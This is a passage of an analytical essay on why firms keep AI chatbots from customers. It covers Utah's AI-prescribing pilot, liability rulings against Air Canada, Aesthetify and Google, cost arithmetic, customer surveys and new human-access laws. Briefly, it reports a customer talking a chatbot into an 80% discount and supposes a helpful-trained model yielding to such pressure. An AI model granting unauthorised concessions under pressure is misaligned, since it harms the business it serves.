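If unreliability is what holds firms back, they should relax their checks as an agent proves itself. A medical pilot in Utah follows this pattern. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne under physicians' oversight. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face with a phone, and within about 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. A shop could extend its trust in the same way to a chatbot that answers questions about refunds, although the products differ.

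According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the pilot has three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
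- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a doctor.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and that patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. A limit like this works well if the system's errors occur mostly in cases that someone can recognise beforehand.

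Because the targets are averages, a system could reach 95% agreement while getting nearly everything wrong for a small group, such as patients who take a particular medicine. Agreement on one prescription per patient also doesn't show whether the system would prescribe the same thing if the patient scanned her face again. And 500 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If none of them has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170.

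Utah had already tried a similar approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which about 10% would get a random safety review. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with one class is weak evidence about another.

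Some doctors were dissatisfied with these arrangements. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Sunil writes that experts including Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors.

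Nolla also had to accept conditions unrelated to how well its system performs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and states that Utah does not endorse the technology. Under the agreement, Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This applies to all patients, including the first 100, whose prescriptions two physicians have approved.

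## The view that firms hold back because they must answer for what the model says

The second explanation for firms' caution is liability. If a single mistake is expensive enough, it may be sensible to keep even a fairly reliable model away from customers. Utah's ban on disclaimers, for example, determines who pays when Nolla's system makes a mistake, however rarely that happens.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

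The best-known case on this point is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over the price of two flights. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the decision, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot wrongly replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the lower fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which did not allow claims after the trip.

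Moffatt paid full price for a flight each way and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its employees conceded by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee also pointed out the link and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Neither side had a lawyer, and there was no oral hearing.

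Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had not used the term. This is a civil wrong with five elements, and he found all of them:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently, because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.
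- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, having no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
- This reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but never explained why. Rivers summarized this as "in effect" a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and later accounts often attribute that phrase to the airline itself. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

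The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada then relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its contract with passengers, but didn't give the tribunal the relevant terms. It also asked for credit for a C$200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, which failed too because Moffatt had not accepted the coupon.

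Rivers awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for tribunal fees. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. They may be slightly too low, because the two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used.

The decision is narrower than its fame suggests. Rivers applied the standard of reasonable care rather than strict liability, under which a firm would pay for a false statement no matter how careful it had been. A firm that took reasonable care could therefore, in principle, give a customer a wrong answer and owe nothing. Air Canada didn't tell the Civil Resolution Tribunal how its chatbot worked or how it had been tested. A firm with good test records would have a better defence, though nobody yet knows how much testing a court would expect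 for a system whose answers vary. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind the courts, and an airline with a lawyer might have made much better arguments in a higher court. Air Canada's chatbot may not even have been a language model, but Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on whether it was.

### When a promise binds the firm

Damages for negligent misrepresentation make up for a loss, but they don't force a firm to keep its word. Suppose the kettle shop's chatbot wrongly agrees to refund the £80 kettle, and the customer posts it back. Damages should put her in the position she would have been in without the false statement, so she would get her kettle and her postage back, but not the £80. To get the refund, she would have to show that the shop had agreed to the return.

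Apparent authority could help her do that. In law, an agent acts on behalf of another, called the principal, and has actual authority to do whatever the principal has allowed. Apparent authority covers whatever the principal has led a reasonable customer to think the agent may do. If a manager privately tells a shop assistant never to give more than 10% off, and the assistant agrees to 15%, the shop may have to honour the price, because the customer could not have known about the limit.

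In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa applies this rule to chatbots. A customer-service chatbot carries the firm's brand, appears on an official channel and answers confidently, so a customer has little reason to doubt that its offers are authorised. The firm's instructions to the model are like the manager's private words to the assistant. Hinojosa argues that the firm should bear the risk because it chose the system, set its procedures and can monitor it, while the customer can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. In her view, this doesn't require new law or treating AI as a legal person.

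The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders took a similar position in June 2026. According to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, they argue that an AI agent is an agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it as one. If a company hired people to write summaries, it would be liable for any inaccuracies in them, and Schneier and Sanders see no reason to excuse a company that uses software instead.

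Rivers didn't need the law of agency because he treated the chatbot as part of a website. That approach works well enough for a wrong statement about a policy, but less well for a model that negotiates a price or accepts a return, since a web page doesn't negotiate. As firms give models more tools, the law of agency will probably matter more than it did in Moffatt.

Both negligent misrepresentation and apparent authority protect only reasonable customers. The customer with the kettle is reasonable because shops often give refunds, this shop does allow 60 days at Christmas, and she asked an ordinary question. A customer who spends an hour talking a chatbot into an 80% discount, as one reportedly did at a small British firm, would find it much harder to claim they believed the firm had agreed to it. Some cases are less clear. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer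 Revokes It*, reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good, although Hughes thought it reasonable.

So absurd promises, which get the most attention online, may be the least dangerous in court. A firm is much more likely to have to pay for a plausible mistake such as Air Canada's, and plausible mistakes are also harder for its staff to notice.

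### Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick

Most of the other recent rulings come from Germany, and none is about a promise quite like Air Canada's. The closest is a decision of 12 May 2026 by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 its chatbot told a visitor that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then offered an appointment. When the visitor asked which specialist title they held, it named one that doesn't exist. Neither doctor had completed any such specialist training, and a consumer association sued.

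Aesthetify said that a contractor had built the chatbot and given it only the company's texts, none of which contained the false claim. The website advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the company, so the chatbot may have attributed those titles to the wrong people.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen its answers. The court replied that the chatbot was a technical tool the company used to talk to customers, and that the company had enough control over it. After the association complained, Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off, then added an instruction to answer questions about qualifications neutrally and a filter that removed the German word for a medical specialist. The court treated the speed of this repair as evidence of control. It reasoned that the company could have made the changes before launch, because people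 considering cosmetic treatment would obviously ask about qualifications.

Aesthetify also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The court thought the opposite more likely, because many people believe machines make fewer mistakes than humans. It added that the company would be unlikely to have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. The court did not decide whether a firm must answer for a false statement that a user provoked with a leading question.

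The ruling is stricter than Moffatt in that the association, which wanted an order to stop the false claims, did not have to prove under German unfair-competition law that the company had been careless. The court discussed the company's precautions only to show that the result would have been the same even if carelessness had mattered. But the immediate cost was small. Aesthetify has to pay €260 for the association's warning letter, plus interest and court costs. It also risks a fine of up to €250,000 if it is at fault for another such claim. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the ruling was not final in June and that the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

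DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Hamm and Moffatt rulings as early signs that judges will hold firms to the same standards for a chatbot's statements as for static content. Two rulings are not many, but the courts were in different legal systems and rejected much the same excuses.

### Google in Munich

Sixteen days after the Hamm decision, a Munich court ruled against a much larger company, Google, over its AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the search results (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for a scam. The overview for that search began by stating that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, then described the supposed scam and advised victims. The model had confused the publisher with unrelated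 companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of these claims about the publisher or a related company, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine is responsible for other people's pages only after someone has reported an obvious violation, partly because it can't check the whole web and the web would be unusable without it. The court refused to give AI Overviews the same protection because this overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure and claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could have compared it with the sources, and people can search the web without such summaries. The court also noted that the publishers could not have sued the owners of the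 linked pages, because those owners had never made the claims.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a chance to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. German press law already applies this rule to front-page headlines, which many people read without turning to the article. The court added that the overviews would lose much of their value if everyone had to check them. Checking the links may not help much either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of the overviews' answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones.

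By the time of the ruling, Google's search engine was producing different text for these queries, and Google argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition. According to PPC Land, which covers online marketing, the court disagreed because the same claims could appear again. Any firm whose model varies its answers would have this problem, because it can show a judge a corrected web page but can't prove that a model will never repeat a mistake.

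Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, and there has been no news of a decision since. Google describes the errors as specific and narrow.

The Munich case differs from a broken promise to a customer. The publishers were not Google's customers in this dispute and had not relied on anything Google told them. They complained about what it told other people, and they wanted it to stop rather than to pay damages. Google also runs both the model and the search engine, whereas the kettle shop would probably rent its model from another company. But the court refused to treat a model's output as somebody else's words or to make readers responsible for checking it, and that reasoning carries over to the shop.

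Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this position. He cites the Munich and Hamm rulings, a Hamburg decision about a chatbot's fabrication, and a Frankfurt decision about a Google AI Overview. The Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for the overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Beckmann (2026) reports that a Berlin court ruled in Google's favour four days after the Munich judgment, in a case about AI summaries that compared branded perfumes with cheap imitations. The Berlin court held that Google was not using the trademarks itself, because it did not steer the content and only provided the technical means of presenting other people's material. Trademark law applies a different test from the law on false statements, but it is still hard to reconcile the Munich court's view of Google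 as the author of its summaries with the Berlin court's view of it as little more than a conduit. A higher court may have to resolve the conflict.

### Advice to deployers, and disclaimers

Lawyers mostly tell firms to assume they will be liable. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) write that no reported South African case has tested the point, but that courts there may well follow the reasoning in Moffatt. They advise companies to set up governance frameworks, compliance checks and human oversight before the first local case, and warn that the risk may extend to AI systems run by outside suppliers.

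Britain's CMA likewise wants experienced staff to review a model's exchanges. In the US, some of the newest rules concern access to a person rather than what a chatbot may promise. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) and *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describe such measures in California and New York City.

The Hamm ruling suggests that a firm should list the questions customers are bound to ask and that affect what they buy, such as those about prices, refunds and qualifications, and test the chatbot on them before launch. For any it still gets wrong, the firm can have software insert a fixed answer. This wouldn't catch every mistake, but a court is less likely to forgive a mistake on an obvious question than on an obscure one.

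A cheaper option is to put a notice under the chat window stating that AI can make mistakes. Hinojosa opposes letting firms rely on such boilerplate, because they would be inviting customers to trust an official channel while refusing to stand behind it. The rulings leave some room for disclaimers. Rivers might have considered a contractual defence if Air Canada had produced its tariff. The Munich court mentioned that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, which suggests that a clear warning in the text itself could have made some difference. But the Hamm and Munich courts both rejected the public's general awareness that AI makes mistakes as an excuse for a firm, and a standard notice adds little to that awareness.

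A precise notice would probably protect the kettle shop better. If the chat window states that the chatbot cannot approve refunds and that only an email from staff counts, a customer who has read this has little reason to believe that the chatbot has agreed to one. But the notice also makes the chatbot less useful, because staff must again handle every refund. A firm can use such a notice most safely where customers don't need the chatbot to make commitments.

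### A break-even sum

The amount of caution that liability justifies depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how much each one costs. Suppose each automated conversation saves a firm $5 in staff time and each false promise costs it $812, roughly the Moffatt award if we ignore the currency. If a share p of conversations ends in a false promise, the firm gains 5 − 812p dollars per conversation on average. Automation therefore saves money as long as p is below 5/812, which is about 0.6%, or one conversation in 162.

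Both inputs are invented or borrowed, and the answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Break-even share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Each false promise costs $812 | 0.62% |
| The firm pays the damages at once and avoids interest and fees ($651) | 0.77% |
| Each claim also takes $1,000 of staff and legal time | 0.28% |
| Only one customer in ten who receives a false promise claims | 6.2% |
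| Employees would have made false promises in 0.3% of the same conversations | 0.92% |

Most wrong answers probably cost far less than $812. Many customers never find out that an answer was wrong, some don't think a claim is worth the trouble, and a mistake about a kettle costs £80 at most. So liability alone would not stop a firm from automating ordinary enquiries unless its model was quite bad. The GPT-5.4 agent that failed a fifth of its attempts at retail tasks would be too unreliable if every failure were a false promise and a tenth of the customers made a claim. But those tasks are harder than most real enquiries, and many failures don't involve a promise.

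An average also hides rare large losses. For example, a mistake that costs $500,000 and occurs once in 100,000 conversations would add $5 to the average cost of a conversation, which cancels the whole saving. A firm with 20,000 conversations a year would have about an 82% chance of avoiding such a mistake in any one year. In those years its accounts would show $100,000 saved, and the managers who had warned against the chatbot would seem too cautious.

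A chatbot can also repeat the same error across many conversations. Suppose the kettle shop has 1,000 conversations a day and one customer in fifty asks about returning a sale item. The chatbot answers all of these customers correctly until someone rewrites the policy page, then answers all of them wrongly. It now makes 20 false promises a day, which at $812 each cost $16,240, against a daily saving of $5,000. Tests run before the change would have found nothing wrong, and the loss grows until somebody notices.

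Damage to a firm's reputation is harder to estimate. Air Canada lost C$812.02 over its chatbot's mistake in February 2024, and more than two and a half years later South African lawyers were still using the case as their main example of what not to do. Any sensible estimate of what the chatbot cost Air Canada would include this damage as well as the award. But the publicity may make the next firm's mistake less newsworthy, so the harm to Air Canada's reputation isn't necessarily a good guide to what other firms would face.

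### Whether liability slows useful adoption

If firms have to pay for a model's mistakes but don't receive all the benefits of its good answers, they may hold back too much. A customer who gets correct advice at three in the morning gains something the shop can't charge for. Leaders League's *German court ruling puts AI developers' liability under scrutiny as Google appeals* reports Google's version of this objection, that direct liability could create legal uncertainty and hinder innovation.

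Hinojosa replies that liability encourages firms to improve their chatbots, design clearer limits and keep people involved. She also argues that innovation that works only by shifting costs to consumers doesn't deserve the subsidy. In Munich, Google suggested that liability could make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence.

How much liability discourages firms from releasing useful systems depends on the legal standard. Under a reasonable-care rule like the one in Moffatt, a firm that tests and monitors its chatbot properly shouldn't have to pay for the errors that remain, so it has less reason to withhold the chatbot than under strict liability, where it would pay for those errors too. Google has a better point about uncertainty, because no court has explained what reasonable care means for a language model. A cautious lawyer who doesn't know what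 the law requires will tell the firm to leave a wide margin of safety, and that advice could keep useful systems from customers even if the eventual rule is mild.

### Why firms let employees talk to customers

The main difficulty for the liability view is that firms also answer for what their employees say. A shop assistant can promise a refund that the policy forbids, and the shop may have to honour it. Shops still let assistants answer customers without having someone else approve each reply. If the law treats a model's mistakes much as it treats an employee's, liability alone can't explain why a firm trusts an employee to talk to customers but not a model.

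The timing doesn't support the liability view much either. The American Banker survey that found a wide gap between office and customer use probably took place a month before the Moffatt decision, so the ruling probably didn't cause that gap, although fear of regulators may have. Since then, firms have given models more contact with customers, even as rulings against deployers have accumulated. The engineers Pan and colleagues surveyed also put technical performance ahead of compliance.

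Defenders of the view can reply that the same legal rule has different consequences for employees and models. An employee who invents discounts can lose her job, and knowing this makes her careful in advance. A firm can correct a model's known mistakes, as Aesthetify did when it changed its chatbot's behaviour for every future customer with an instruction and a filter. But it has less control over mistakes it hasn't yet discovered, because the threat of dismissal doesn't make a model careful.

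Another difference is that employees mostly make separate mistakes. If 100 assistants shared the kettle shop's 1,000 daily conversations and one of them had misread the rule on sale items, she would misinform roughly one customer every five days, while the chatbot would misinform 20 a day. Her colleagues might also correct her. Employees share some errors, such as those caused by an outdated staff handbook, and not all of a model's errors repeat. A model that errs inconsistently is less likely to misinform many customers in the same way, but it is harder to fix.

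The Moffatt case also suggests that a chatbot's mistakes are easier to prove than those an employee makes by phone. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone on the day of the first booking, and the tribunal had no evidence that the employee said anything about retroactive claims, but a screenshot showed the chatbot's answer. An employee's email is just as good a record, but a firm that moves its phone calls to a chatbot gives every customer a written copy of whatever the chatbot gets wrong.

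The most interesting reply is about what employees do when their instructions don't cover a situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that no contract covers every situation, but people can still work under incomplete contracts because law and shared norms fill in the gaps. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though nobody mentioned it. A robot whose reward depends only on delivering boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare that reward to a badly incomplete contract without the surrounding norms that make such contracts workable between people.

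A returns policy is incomplete in the same way. It doesn't tell the shop assistant to refuse an 80% discount to someone who has been pestering her for an hour, or to ask a manager when a sale item arrives broken on the last day of the return period, but she knows roughly what the owner would want. The robot in the 2018 example had learned from no human writing, whereas today's language models have learned from an enormous amount and know a lot of this too. That makes the reply weaker than it was. But a model may know a norm and still not follow it under pressure. If it has been told to be helpful, it may give in to a persistent customer when an assistant would fetch her manager.

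## The view that customers and costs set the limit

The third explanation is that many customers want to be able to reach a person, so a firm that automates its customer service still has to pay for staff, and its savings may not cover the cost of the software. A model might therefore not be worth using with customers even if it never gave in to persistent ones. A firm could think highly of a model and use it throughout the office but still keep it off the helpline, so an outsider could infer very little about the model from the firm's caution.

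### What customers want

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, both consumers and business buyers, in February and March 2026. It found that 87% considered it essential that a company using generative AI for customer service also offer a way to reach a person, while 50% found their interactions easier when companies used generative AI. If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least 37% of customers held both views, so the demand for a person isn't confined to people who dislike AI. Even someone who settles every query with a chatbot may want the option of reaching a person in case it fails.

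In the same survey, Gartner (2026) found that customers resolving a problem were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. Use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022, even though language models improved greatly in that time.

Eric Keller, an analyst at Gartner, concludes that the disappointing results of customer-facing generative AI have "less to do with technology limitations" than with a mismatch with what customers expect. He argues that many company chatbots only answer questions, while customers increasingly want AI to book appointments or update accounts. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% have had it complete a task for them, and the figure is 74% among business buyers.

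Gartner sells advice to the managers who run these chatbots, so it may have an interest in blaming customer expectations, which a consultant can help with, rather than a weak model that only a developer can fix. This interest is no reason to doubt its percentages. But Keller's explanation is also an interpretation, since asking customers what they use and want doesn't show why a firm's investment failed.

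He may also be wrong to contrast technology with expectations. A chatbot that can only answer questions disappoints customers because the firm gave it no tools, and the firm may have withheld them because agents with tools still fail too often. In that case, the customers' disappointment comes partly from the model's limits.

### Why a busy chatbot can save little

The evidence on returns comes from a separate Gartner survey of 1,303 senior leaders across ten business functions, run from January to April 2026. Service and support leaders had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, the most of any function, but only 24% of them could demonstrate positive financial returns across their uses of it. If the ten functions were about equally represented, that is 24% of roughly 130 people. Some of the other 76% may have broken even or never measured the result. The figure also covers both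 AI that helps staff and AI that talks to customers, so it can't show that customer-facing use has worse returns than internal use, a claim this view depends on.

But firms have good reason to expect poor returns, because the questions a chatbot handles best are usually the ones that took staff the least time. Suppose a shop gets 600 simple enquiries a day, such as "where is my order?", which take an employee three minutes each, and 400 difficult ones, which take 12 minutes each. A chatbot that resolves every simple enquiry removes 60% of the enquiries but only 27% of the 6,600 minutes staff spend answering them.

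Difficult enquiries may also take longer than before, because the customer has already tried the chatbot without success and has to explain everything again. The table shows the effect if this adds two minutes to each difficult enquiry and staff cost $30 an hour.

| What the chatbot resolves | Staff time saved per day | Value of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All simple enquiries, with no extra time on the rest | 1,800 minutes (27%) | $900 |
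| All simple enquiries, with two extra minutes on each of the rest | 1,000 minutes (15%) | $500 |
| All simple and half the difficult enquiries, with two extra minutes on each of the rest | 3,800 minutes (58%) | $1,900 |

In the second case, the shop loses money if each of the 1,000 conversations costs more than 50 cents to run. The inputs are invented, but the pattern should be common, and it makes the liability problem worse. The shop saves about 83 cents for each enquiry the chatbot resolves, before paying for the software. One false promise as expensive as Air Canada's, which cost $812, would cancel the saving from almost 1,000 resolved enquiries. The same risk would look much more tolerable if automation saved $5 a conversation.

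The third case offers the most money, but it requires a model that can handle difficult enquiries. The record on such enquiries is poor, at least for older systems. Brinsa cites a 2023 Gartner survey, which New York City used to support its proposed rules. It found that chatbots resolved 58% of the returns and cancellations they received, but only 17% of billing disputes. Many of those chatbots were probably scripted. Poor financial returns are therefore partly a reliability problem, and a better model would improve them.

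Software suppliers have started to take on some of the risk. According to PYMNTS, Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. In the second case above, the shop would then pay for only 600 conversations and could afford 83 cents for each. But this pricing works only if both sides can tell a resolved conversation from an abandoned one. Brinsa points out that a customer who gives up after the third irrelevant answer closes the chat without reaching an employee, just like one whose problem is solved. A firm that counts only the conversations that never reach its staff will therefore overestimate how well its chatbot is doing.

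Most firms also don't turn the time they save directly into layoffs. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service leaders in September and October 2025 and found that 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027. The survey also found that 63% were shrinking their teams gradually by not replacing people who left, and 85% were giving staff additional duties. These approaches may be sensible, but they delay the savings.

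### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Verizon

A few companies have publicly changed course, and commentators often treat them as proof that AI customer service doesn't work.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees, customers were as satisfied as with human staff, and resolving a problem took under two minutes instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight when organising its customer service and had ended up with lower quality. Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept the assistant, and later that year it said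 the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its phone lines. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. It said it had not adequately considered everything relevant to the business when it judged the jobs redundant, and it let the employees choose to stay, move to another role or leave.

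Commonwealth Bank and Klarna reversed their staffing decisions but kept their AI available to customers, and neither blamed a false statement by the AI. Commonwealth Bank had misjudged how many people it still needed, which is the mistake a manager would make after counting enquiries instead of the minutes they took. Klarna's case is harder to classify, because "lower quality" could mean wrong answers, shallow ones, or customers who wanted a person and couldn't get one. Both cases support the claim that savings are smaller than they first appear. They are weak evidence that smaller savings lead firms to keep language models away from customers, since neither firm did so.

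The evidence in the Verizon case is much thinner. *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI Has Turned Live Chat* (Sohail, 2026) describes a Reddit complaint by a customer of the American phone company. A representative had blamed her poor connection on an old address in her account. When she objected that someone else nearby had the same problem, the representative replied, "that is an excellent catch, and you are 100% right". Readers recognised the style of ChatGPT, and Sohail treats the representative as a chatbot. But the article rests on one thread and includes no account from Verizon of what it had automated, what went wrong or what it did next. An employee who pasted in a reply drafted by a language model would have produced the same message. The customer couldn't tell which had happened, and it may not have mattered much to her, since the explanation was wrong either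 way.

### A right to reach a person

From 1 January 2027, large firms in California will have less choice about whether to keep people available under Assembly Bill 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally and protects customers who live in California. These businesses must not present a chatbot as human, and during business hours they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where they provide customer service.

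Once a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to set a specific time within one business day for a person to call. After the customer reaches someone, the business must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. Hospitals are exempt for most of their communications, and the 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A business can show good faith simply by having "commercially reasonable" standards designed to achieve compliance.

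The callback option makes the law much cheaper to follow. Suppose a company gets 120 requests for a person in its busiest hour and 30 in each of the other nine, spread evenly within each hour, and every request takes ten minutes. To answer everyone immediately, it would need 20 people in the busiest hour. With waits of up to 15 minutes, it would need 16. If it can book calls for quieter times, including the next morning, seven people can handle the whole day's requests. This saves the company money, but a traveller stranded at an airport may have to wait until the next morning for help.

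An earlier version of the bill was stricter, and Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected in March to its requirement that companies connect customers to a person within five minutes. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in a coalition letter that companies had invested in digital processes because these were often quicker and safer for users. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's office (2026), speaking for the bill's author, agreed that automated systems handle routine requests efficiently, but said they often struggle when a situation needs judgment, flexibility or empathy. A union asked for the law as well as customers. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Lawmaker proposes guaranteed access to human customer service* reports that the bill's sponsor was a district of the Communications Workers of America,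 which has an obvious interest in keeping people employed to answer phones.

New York City proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that it would apply to any company doing business in the city, whatever its size, if technology does all or substantially all of the communicating. The rule would also cover old phone menus. Companies would have to disclose the automation and could not repeatedly send customers to menus that don't address their problem or give them irrelevant or incorrect answers. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and when any rule takes effect depends partly on how many comments it receives.

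The proposal doesn't guarantee a conversation with a person, despite the headlines. Brinsa explains that the city would presume a violation if a company offered no way to reach a person, but the company could rebut the presumption. The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the company can offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address or a callback.

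Both measures limit what firms can save by automating, no matter how good the model is. A large company in California would still have to staff its phones in 2027, even if its chatbot were flawless. But these laws are too recent to explain the caution that earlier surveys recorded. They also don't discourage firms from using a model as the first point of contact, since California's rules on access to a person apply to large companies whether or not they use a chatbot.

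### Dislike of machines, or experience of bad ones

If customers want a person because they dislike talking to any machine, even a good one, then firms that keep models away from them are responding to that dislike, and their caution has little to do with the models. If customers want a person because company chatbots have failed them, their preference is evidence about those chatbots, though perhaps about old ones.

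The popularity of outside AI tools is strong evidence against a general dislike of AI among customers. Someone who hated dealing with machines would be unlikely to ask ChatGPT why her router keeps disconnecting. In an earlier Gartner survey of 5,801 people in the US, from January and February 2025, 54% trusted human staff more than AI for recommendations about products and services, but 32% trusted AI more.

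When Gartner asked unwilling customers what might change their minds about dealing with AI, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person if needed. This also suggests that their reluctance comes from experience, since that option matters most to people who expect the AI might fail. Keller adds that customers who are forced through several unsuccessful attempts with AI before reaching a person are less likely to use it again. In a public comment on New York's proposal that Brinsa describes, a pharmacy customer complained of shouting at an AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message. The customer didn't ask for a person and would have been content with voicemail.

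However, outside tools and company chatbots do different jobs. ChatGPT can explain a warranty or draft a complaint, but it can't normally issue a refund. Gartner notes that customers still come to the company for transactions, account details and complicated problems. People might welcome advice from a machine but still want a person to make decisions about their money.

Customers might also object to a shop's chatbot because the shop controls it and keeps £80 whenever the chatbot wrongly refuses a refund. The provider of an outside tool has no such stake in the answer. A customer could therefore trust language models in general, and even think the shop's model capable, but suspect that the shop has set it up to refuse refunds. Better accuracy alone wouldn't remove that suspicion.

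An experiment could separate these explanations. A company would randomly assign its customers to one of two chatbots, one of which resolves many more problems than the other. It would tell everyone that they were dealing with AI and let them reach a person in one step. It would then follow the same customers for several months and count how many asked for a person before the chatbot had answered anything. If customers had learned to distrust chatbots, these requests should fall among customers with the better chatbot after they had used it a few times. If they disliked machines as such, the requests should stay about the same.

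Researchers could test whether customers are suspicious of the company by letting a third group use an outside AI tool that can see their orders and start refunds just as the company's chatbot can. If customers used that tool willingly but avoided an equally good company chatbot, neither poor performance nor a dislike of machines would explain the difference.

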